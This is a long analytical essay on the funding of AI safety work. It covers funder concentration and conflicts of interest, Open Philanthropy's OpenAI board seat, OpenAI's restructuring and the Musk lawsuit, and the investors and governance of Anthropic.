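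A recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round guessed that groups in the affected categories could approach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and estimated that these groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants in that round. The fund responded to the gaps by distributing over $19 million, against an initial target of $5 million to $15 million. Other donors therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* defended Moskovitz by saying that he still gave more to the commenter's favourite causes than anyone else alive.

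Moskovitz and Tuna were entitled to stop, and the reason they gave is believable. But a decision about less than 5% of their giving could threaten most of a small group's budget, much as a modest grant from the Garland Fund was the NAACP's largest. Grantees also learned from the withdrawal that approval from Open Philanthropy's experts might not be enough if the couple lost interest. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Berger described a shift towards working with more donors, which could make Coefficient itself less dependent on the couple.

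### Moving between funders and labs

Hiring also spreads influence. People have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer, whether they are grantmakers who might join a lab or researchers who might become grantmakers at Coefficient. People who change jobs also keep friends at their old workplace. The Garland Fund had a similar problem. Witt thinks conflicts of interest were almost inevitable there because the Fund relied on its directors' expertise, and they knew most about the projects they were personally involved in. A growing share of its grants went to projects that insiders sponsored. Witt adds that the conflicts were ideological rather than financial, and that whether they did harm depends on whether the grants served the Fund's mission.

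Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023. He left for a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*), and later joined Anthropic. The time in between makes it harder to argue that the prospect of a job at Anthropic influenced his grantmaking. He had a much older personal connection to the company, having disclosed in 2017 that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded it. His move to Anthropic shows how closely the funder and the lab were connected, but not that he favoured Anthropic in any particular grant.

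Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, moved directly to Anthropic in 2025 to help shape the character and values of its Claude models. After he announced the move, a critic asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company. The critic argued that someone judging whether a model is safe should make sure they would not lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Honourable people can rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for AI risk.

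Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares anyway, at least at first, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. The money could fund donations, and he acknowledged that he also cared about personal security, freedom to choose later work and perhaps raising children. He also asked what rule would be best for everyone. If safety staff are expected to refuse equity and the lab doesn't replace it with cash of equal value, they take a large pay cut, and some good researchers may choose other work.

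Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, thought that equity was a minor source of bias and that the people one lives and works among have far more effect. Even living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco, they thought, could matter ten times as much. Critics replied that people often don't know what influences them, so an employee's sense of being unaffected is weak evidence. One critic accepted that colleagues' beliefs might distort judgement more than shares do, and concluded that lab staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist the social pressure.

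That last position seems right about bias, since a larger source of bias is no reason to ignore a smaller one that is easier to remove. But it doesn't settle how to weigh the cost of refusing, especially for someone who would give most of the money away. There was also disagreement about credibility. Outsiders may trust a safety researcher more if the researcher owns no shares, but colleagues may listen more closely to someone who argues for caution against their own financial interest.

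If the employee is right about social influence, selling shares will not make a funder independent of a lab either. Even if Good Ventures gives away its equity, Coefficient's staff will still have former colleagues at Anthropic.

### One large funder or several?

The obvious remedy for dependence is more funders, and Lewars would prefer two organisations of Coefficient's size to one twice as large. A grantee could then survive one programme officer's mistake, and a scandal at one funder would do less damage to the field. Different funders could also specialise, because a $100,000 starting grant and a $100 million grant need different kinds of scrutiny. In support, he cites Coefficient's statement that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If so, strong projects are short of money because the couple behind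 Good Ventures will not fund them.

There are also good arguments for a single expert funder. It can see the whole field and avoid paying twice for the same work, which Lewars says happens when large grantmakers fail to coordinate. Coefficient also has years of practice, while new foundations would probably make worse grants at first and might poach their staff from Coefficient.

More seriously, independent funders are exposed to the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead with something alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. Suppose a project would do harm, perhaps by publishing a dangerous technique, and each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With *n* funders judging independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Suppose also that each funder has a 70% chance of recognising a good project. The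 table compares different numbers of funders, both when one funder's support is enough and when a project needs support from two.

| Arrangement | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 5% | 70% |
| Five funders, any one can pay | 23% | 99.8% |
| Fifteen funders, any one can pay | 54% | over 99.9% |
| Five funders, two must agree | 2% | 97% |
| Fifteen funders, two must agree | 17% | over 99.9% |

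Lewars accepts that the objection is serious, particularly in AI safety. He answers that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen large funders, which is much safer than hundreds. That is true in this example, but fifteen funders acting alone would still pay for the harmful project more than half the time. His better answer is that the paper that named the curse recommends sharing information and giving weight to the group's judgement, rather than handing the decision to one person. A lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. In the table, five funders who require a second supporter do better than a single funder on both kinds of project.

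Funders already differ on this. Coefficient usually requires a second approval, so even a single large funder can have an internal check. The S-process can fund a project on one recommender's enthusiasm, which helps unusual projects find support but also increases exposure to the curse.

The figures also depend on funders making their mistakes independently. If funders hire from the same community and read the same assessments, they will tend to miss the same good projects and approve the same bad ones, so adding more funders will make less difference. Lewars acknowledges this problem and says new funders should look for staff outside effective altruism.

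Lewars has a financial interest in the outcome. He advises donors for a living and manages a small global health fund that distributes about $3 million a year, and he thinks the fund could be a major force at $50 million to $100 million. He discloses both roles and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. The discount should apply mainly to his confidence that new funders would soon become good at the job, since he has little evidence for it and the case for a second opinion on risky grants doesn't depend on his word.

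## What did donors get for funding OpenAI?

OpenAI started as a charity, and its early donors had two ways to keep it to its mission. The law ties a charity's assets to its stated purpose, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gained a seat on the board through a $30 million grant in 2017. Neither prevented OpenAI from growing into a company worth about $500 billion by early 2026, although the charity still formally controls that company and owns about a quarter of it.

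### What the founders pledged and what arrived

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless, told them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) published his email and reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was about $135 million, roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

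FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's later lawsuit, puts his gifts at about $38 million. Of that, $12.7 million paid for office space, and most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million, which he stopped in 2017 during a fight over control. According to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman testified that this left "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. Its major donors included Good Ventures and Alameda Research, the trading firm of the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. OpenAI also named Jaan Tallinn as a new donor when Musk left the board that February. Three of the movement's best-known funders had given to OpenAI before it had a commercial arm.

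A donor who gives to an American charity no longer owns the money. The charity must use it for charitable purposes, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not. The donor may also keep a right to sue if the gift created a charitable trust. A trust requires an intention to create it, property for it to hold, and a charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital can create one if it is for medical research, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes. Musk's position was weak on paper. He gave through a fiscal sponsor and then through donor-advised funds, so other charities owned the money before OpenAI did. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* that no contract or gift agreement recorded any conditions.

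### Open Philanthropy's grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. It would give $10 million a year for three years in general support, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. In announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

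Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI might transform the world within 20 years. If it did, the few labs at the front of the field would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups working only on risk. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description. A close relationship with one of them could give safety research more legitimacy, improve the careers of people who did it, and help Open Philanthropy learn how the field worked. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and saw the disagreement as a reason to talk to the lab.

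The announcement also disclosed close ties between the two organisations. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These were serious conflicts of interest, and they directly affected the argument for the grant, because Open Philanthropy had identified the leading labs largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. But it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, and OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the field. A disinterested adviser might well have chosen the same two labs, so the disclosures do not show that friendship changed the decision.

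Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations' leaders agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be making a significant contribution to reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to make one. The grant page lists these questions but no results, and much of the later argument about the grant has drawn on remarks by people involved.

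### Was the seat cheap?

Some observers thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was a bargain, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced. Ben Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, and he expected later donors to take it as a sign that experts on AI risk approved of OpenAI.

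Commenters on his post replied that OpenAI had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it had little need for anyone's approval. One added that OpenAI did not yet have all the money it had been pledged, so $30 million might matter more than the headline figure suggested. The charity's later accounts support that commenter. The grant was about 22% of all the money the charity raised, and if Good Ventures paid the scheduled $10 million in 2018, it supplied a fifth of that year's donations. Hoffman argued that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he thought increased the risk.

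Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

Another defender, who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The defender argued that the lab would have run short of money earlier and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its first backers would have given more. A critic answered that each extra experiment in frontier research improves the odds of a breakthrough, so $30 million could have helped OpenAI get the results that attracted Microsoft.

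Neither side can prove what would have happened without the grant. But those who defend it by saying that others would have supplied the money anyway should accept that nearly all its value had to come from the board seat.

Karnofsky's work on the board is mostly private. The same defender said he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. According to one second-hand report, a colleague said the seat had led to good changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can't check either claim. Even insiders would find a director's influence hard to measure, because the board might have made the same decision without that director's advice.

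### The charity creates a company

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building the most capable AI would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than donors would give. Musk and OpenAI dispute what happened next. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes notes of a call in which Musk discussed moving to a for-profit structure and said only that the charity should still exist "in some form". OpenAI says the talks collapsed because he wanted full control. Musk cites an email he sent in September 2017, refusing to provide free funding for a start-up, and Altman's reply, in which Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

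Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are the evidence most awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI says he was deciding against Musk's terms to avoid deceiving him. The judge thought the notes could also suggest an intention to deceive.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, OpenAI LP, under the charity's control. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and the charity would receive what was left. An OpenAI witness put the cap at "north of $250 billion". OpenAI then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the company, while the charity kept control and a claim on profits that might never come. When Apollo Research made a similar change in 2026, its nonprofit received cash at an outside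 valuation.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Its return on the 2023 investment was initially capped at $60 billion, but the cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases it would exceed $370 billion (60 × 1.2¹⁰).

In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had meant to fund a closed, for-profit company. Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not respond to either. The court found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer of almost all the charity's assets.

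A board seat clearly gave a funder better access to information about these changes than a donation alone. Karnofsky was a director throughout and was entitled to ask about them, whereas Musk had given up his seat and depended on what Altman chose to send. But in 2021 Karnofsky was one of nine directors, three of whom worked for OpenAI, so he could question a plan and vote against it but could not stop it alone. As a director, he also owed his loyalty to OpenAI rather than to the funder that had put him there.

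### The attempt to dismiss Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. He reportedly backed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, to replace him. The 2017 announcement had described a seat for Karnofsky personally and had not mentioned any right to choose his successor, so keeping someone connected to Open Philanthropy in the seat depended on the other directors' agreement.

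By November 2023 departures had reduced the board to six people: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Toner had ties to effective altruism through her former job, and McCauley through her time on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. Sutskever and D'Angelo are not usually counted as part of the movement.

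A majority of six is four, so the decision needed every one of those votes. The dismissal was therefore partly the movement's work, because it could not have passed without Toner and McCauley, but it also required the agreement of OpenAI's own chief scientist and a technology executive.

The directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* said the underlying complaint was that Altman had told several small untruths, saying different things to different directors to manipulate them. The commenter also said that the board had not warned staff or OpenAI's other stakeholders, and that the interim chief executive threatened to resign unless the board explained itself. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner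 and McCauley left the board.

The four directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the lab without its employees, many of whom stood to profit from the company's success, or without Microsoft, which supplied its computers. This is another case of resource dependence, with the donors at a disadvantage. In 2017 a funder could offer OpenAI a fifth of its money. By 2023 philanthropy supplied almost nothing the company needed, so a director whose seat came from a grant had no resources to bargain with.

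The seat gave people worried about AI risk a say in OpenAI's governance for more than six years, and probably helped Toner onto the board. Open Philanthropy therefore got part of the partnership it wanted. But the only decision that outsiders can trace to directors with movement ties failed within a week, and those directors lost their seats as a result. It is unknown whether OpenAI did more safety research because Karnofsky was there, or whether it would have put Toner on the board without him. The failure doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake, since Open Philanthropy had said it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

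### What the charity still owns

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received a stake of about 26% in the corporation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that the stake was worth roughly $130 billion in January 2026, and that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

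The charity's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly 1,000 times everything donors gave. If the founders had started an ordinary company, private shareholders would own that stake. The change in terms also affected what the charity can expect to receive. Under the old terms, investors and employees might have taken, say, $250 billion before the charity received anything. Under the new terms, the charity gets a simple 26% share of whatever the company eventually pays out.

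| Total paid out | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

If OpenAI merely does well, the charity is better off with its 26% stake than it would have been under the profit cap, but it is much worse off if OpenAI earns the vast profits that the cap was supposed to capture for the public. This comparison simplifies the actual terms. The rising limit on Microsoft's return could have delayed the charity's payout under the cap for years, and the company could dilute the 26% stake by issuing new shares.

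The foundation's control of OpenAI is more doubtful than its ownership. Its directors may have to decide whether the company is taking a risk that its mission forbids, and almost all of them also help to run the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared this with the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s, when the charitable assets went to new foundations whose separate boards had no part in governing the companies. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents the connection as an advantage because the foundation has more to give when the company succeeds. The same connection also means that a director who slows the company down for safety reduces the charity's wealth.

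Despite its name, the foundation is legally a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, as most large private foundations must. A 5% payout on its $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants in 2024. The foundation has since pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, though it had published no timetable as of January 2026, and it has begun to fund safety work.

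OpenAI's charitable purpose helped keep its nonprofit in formal control. Altman told Microsoft in February 2022 that he wanted to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove that control, but the nonprofit still had it more than three years later. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who attached oversight conditions to the 2025 restructuring. A coalition that grew to more than 60 organisations had campaigned over the charity's assets, and Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure. The attorneys general could insist on terms because OpenAI had been a charity from the start, regardless of what its donors had put in writing.

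### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, when he already owned a competing lab, xAI. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his donations on the condition that it stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI replied that he had given the money without conditions, and called the case an attempt to harass a rival.

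The most useful ruling for other donors came before the trial, in January 2026, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor in Musk's position had no right to sue. She relied partly on a 2005 California case in which a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on stated conditions. The university took the money without appointing a qualified professor, and the court let the donor sue even though the attorney general could also have done so. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk kept the same right despite giving through a fiscal sponsor and donor-advised funds, because the intermediaries had made the gifts on his advice.

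In 2025 the judge called it a toss-up whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, and the following January she left the question for trial because the evidence about his conditions conflicted. She did accept that a condition can be valid even when it matches what the charity already intends to do. The ruling would have helped Open Philanthropy less than Musk, because its $30 million was for general support rather than a specific purpose. Its board seat was therefore probably its only hold over OpenAI.

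The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, would make the final decision. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and she adopted their finding. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he was too late to sue over any harm before August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, or before August 2022 for unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had wrongly kept a benefit at his expense.

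The two sides had disagreed about when the time limit for suing began to run. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed to the end of Musk's direct donations in 2017 and the creation of its for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise, whether its leaders had enriched themselves unfairly, or whether Microsoft had helped.

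The result shows a practical weakness in donors' rights. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being swindled, but OpenAI was still a nonprofit then and he had little to sue over. OpenAI changed in stages over the next six years, so a donor who waited until the change was unmistakable risked missing the deadline to sue. A written agreement that named the forbidden changes and required OpenAI to report them would have made the date of a breach much easier to establish.

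Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis covering the case up to August, reports that he had asked for a separate final judgment, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. The court had not entered one, and he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and in July the judge had appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. Musk's companies have another antitrust suit due for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), but it concerns competition between chatbots rather than the charity. The attorneys general can enforce the foundation's charitable purpose even if Musk never gets another hearing.

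## How did movement investors help to found Anthropic, and what do they own?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It was a company from the start, so its early funders bought shares, whereas OpenAI's early donors own no part of the company that grew out of their gifts. Several of Anthropic's early investors are also among the main funders of AI safety nonprofits.

Unlike a donor who makes a grant, a shareholder owns part of the organisation, gains financially when its value rises, and can sell the shares to someone else. As a company grows, it usually brings in new investors, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. An investor with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10%, but only 8% after the company sells 25 new shares to others. The investor still gains if each share is worth more than before. An early shareholder therefore has a financial reason to welcome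 whatever raises the share price, such as more customers, more computing power or lighter regulation.

### The first two rounds

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit that later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures. Estimates of the company's value at the time range from $461 million to $623 million. If those figures include the new money, the investors bought between 20% and 27% of Anthropic.

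Four of the five named investors have close ties to funders in Manifund's tally: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences. Those funders gave $484 million of the $566 million recorded for 2025, or 86%. That share overstates the present conflict of interest, because some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors, and Schmidt and Macroscopic may have sold their shares. Still, an AI safety nonprofit would struggle to find a large funder without close ties to someone who has invested in Anthropic.

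Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round in 2022, when it had about 40 staff. Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, as did McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX supplied $500 million of the total, the largest investment anyone in the movement made in Anthropic, and received non-voting shares.

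### Why they invested

Tallinn had already invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, a 2023 interview, he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". The company would then raise the same amount, but from an investor who worried about AI's risks. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* (2026) reports that before investing in Anthropic he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to look for offers from venture capital firms, because he wanted to replace another investor rather than add resources that would speed AI up.

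He still had doubts. He told Semafor that a company focused on safety was welcome but that "this is proliferation", because one more lab could intensify the competition. He did not take a board seat himself, but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024. His appointment put an Open Philanthropy employee on Anthropic's board soon after Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, left OpenAI's board.

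Tallinn gave a fuller defence in a forum discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. The amount he gives away also rises with his wealth, and his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly. On this view the shares are partly a hedge, since they are likely to pay best when the danger is most urgent.

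He conceded that critics had a fair point if one judges the policy of investing rather than a single purchase. He had in mind functional decision theory, in which you judge a choice by what would follow if everyone who reasons as you do made it. One worried investor who declines changes little, because somebody else buys the shares, but if all of them declined, a new lab might find it harder to recruit and to present itself as the responsible choice.

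The computer engineer Wei Dai, who had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, rejected the argument from decision theory because he doubted that different people's choices are connected closely enough for it to apply. He had declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something that he thought increased the risk, and because he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn replied that the signal of approval had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at around that time. He still did not think that the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

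Much of Tallinn's case rests on his money being replaceable, but he also gave reasons to doubt this. He thought the founders had not wanted venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy much, and that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped them recruit. If so, movement money gave Anthropic something ordinary money would not have. It could have made the company more careful, or made it a serious competitor sooner, and quite possibly both.

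Even so, the argument that someone else would have provided the money is a better defence of buying shares than of making a grant. If other donors had covered Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, little would have changed except that Open Philanthropy would not have gained a board seat. If another investor had bought Tallinn's shares in Anthropic, that investor would now own a stake worth billions and would probably not spend it on AI safety.

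Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have said less about their reasons. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article, which reported that Moskovitz had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety". He also served as a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Tuna told Forbes India that they invested before it was obvious that AI labs would make money.

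In the forum discussion, the critic Tallinn was answering wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so such advice would have involved a serious conflict of interest. But the critic cited no record of any such advice, and Moskovitz had his own reason to back the people who had left OpenAI, because he had broken with it too.

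### What each investor holds

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting options and other rights to shares. The shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17, and fell below $83 the following week, so any dollar figure for a stake can be out of date within days.

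| Investor | Purchase | Holding in late 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | About $60M in 2021 and 2022 | About 1.15% | Exact size |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 2021 round, amount unknown | No more than 0.8%, in a nonprofit | Exact size, and which nonprofit |
| Macroscopic | 2021 and 2022 rounds, amounts unknown | Unknown | Whether it still owns shares |
| FTX | $500M in 2022 | None | None about ownership |

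CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* (2026), which draws on Forbes, puts Tallinn's stake at $15.6 billion at the offer price, about 260 times what he paid through his investment firm, Metaplanet. On paper, his Anthropic shares are worth more than 100 times what he has given to work on AI safety, biosecurity and other threats to humanity's survival, which Ámbito puts at more than $140 million. These figures are estimates. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* (2026) says his exact holding is not public, and Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) reports that estimates differ by billions of euros.

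Tallinn cannot yet spend most of this wealth. Investors with more than 0.5% of Anthropic have agreed not to sell for up to 365 days after the listing. He had already called illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy, and admitted that investing and then giving away the profits works poorly if AI becomes dangerous very soon, because the money may arrive too late to help. How much SFF's applicants can expect from him in later years depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

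Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is harder to estimate. They moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Tuna said that any significant return would go back into philanthropy. Forbes estimated its value at $500 million that November and later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's last funding round before November 2025 had valued it at $183 billion, so a $500 million stake that grew in proportion would have reached only about $2.6 billion by May. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects uncertainty about the number of shares, so $7.7 billion is an upper limit rather than a best estimate.

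Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026), an article about a dispute over the evaluator METR, collected statements about where the shares are. Moskovitz wrote that they are "entirely in our foundation" and that he does not benefit personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said they did not go to Coefficient. The obvious candidate is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, but its latest available tax filing neither confirms nor rules out an Anthropic holding. The filing names hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories, and it may cover a period before the transfer.

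If Good Ventures does hold the shares, Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer take the profits for themselves, but the foundation still has a financial interest in Anthropic because it can give away more when the company does well. If the stake is worth the full $7.7 billion and comes on top of the $10.1 billion of assets in the filing, Anthropic shares would make up 43% of the assets of the foundation that pays for most of Coefficient's grants. Coefficient's October 2026 policy of giving away equity by default applies to its new investments, so it does not determine what will happen to these older shares.

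Macroscopic, which gives from its own funds, is in a similar position if it has kept its shares. Some of the money it grants or invests, including what it invested in Apollo Research, could then come from Anthropic's growth. No public estimate of its holding seems to exist.

The movement no longer holds FTX's shares in Anthropic. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and lawyers working for its creditors took over its assets. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts the holding at roughly 8% of Anthropic and says that institutional buyers paid a reported $884 million for it in 2024. That sum appears to cover only the first of two sales, in March. The second, in June, raised about $450 million, bringing the total to around $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. Even if later funding rounds had cut the holding to 2%, it would have been worth $19 billion by May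 2026. The sale shows a weakness in relying on sympathetic shareholders, who may have to sell to people with no interest in the mission.

### Who controls the company

According to Anthropic's S-1, the seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share that always has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon and Google each hold stock worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but most of it is Class N stock, which strategic partners receive and which has no general vote.

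Tallinn and Moskovitz have almost no voting power under this arrangement. Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes, so a 1.15% stake carries about 0.6% and a 0.8% stake about 0.4%, assuming all the shares are Class A.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders' shares dominate the election of the other three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) points out that the Trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei. It would have to choose directors willing to do so.

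The Trust is meant to have five members. Anthropic chose the first five in 2023, and trustees now elect their successors in consultation with the company. All of the original trustees had professional links to Open Philanthropy or to organisations it funded:

- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.
- Zach Robinson, who led the American arm of Effective Ventures, had worked at Open Philanthropy.
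- Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy separated.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that has received $206 million from Moskovitz and Tuna.
- Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and had founded the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy supported.

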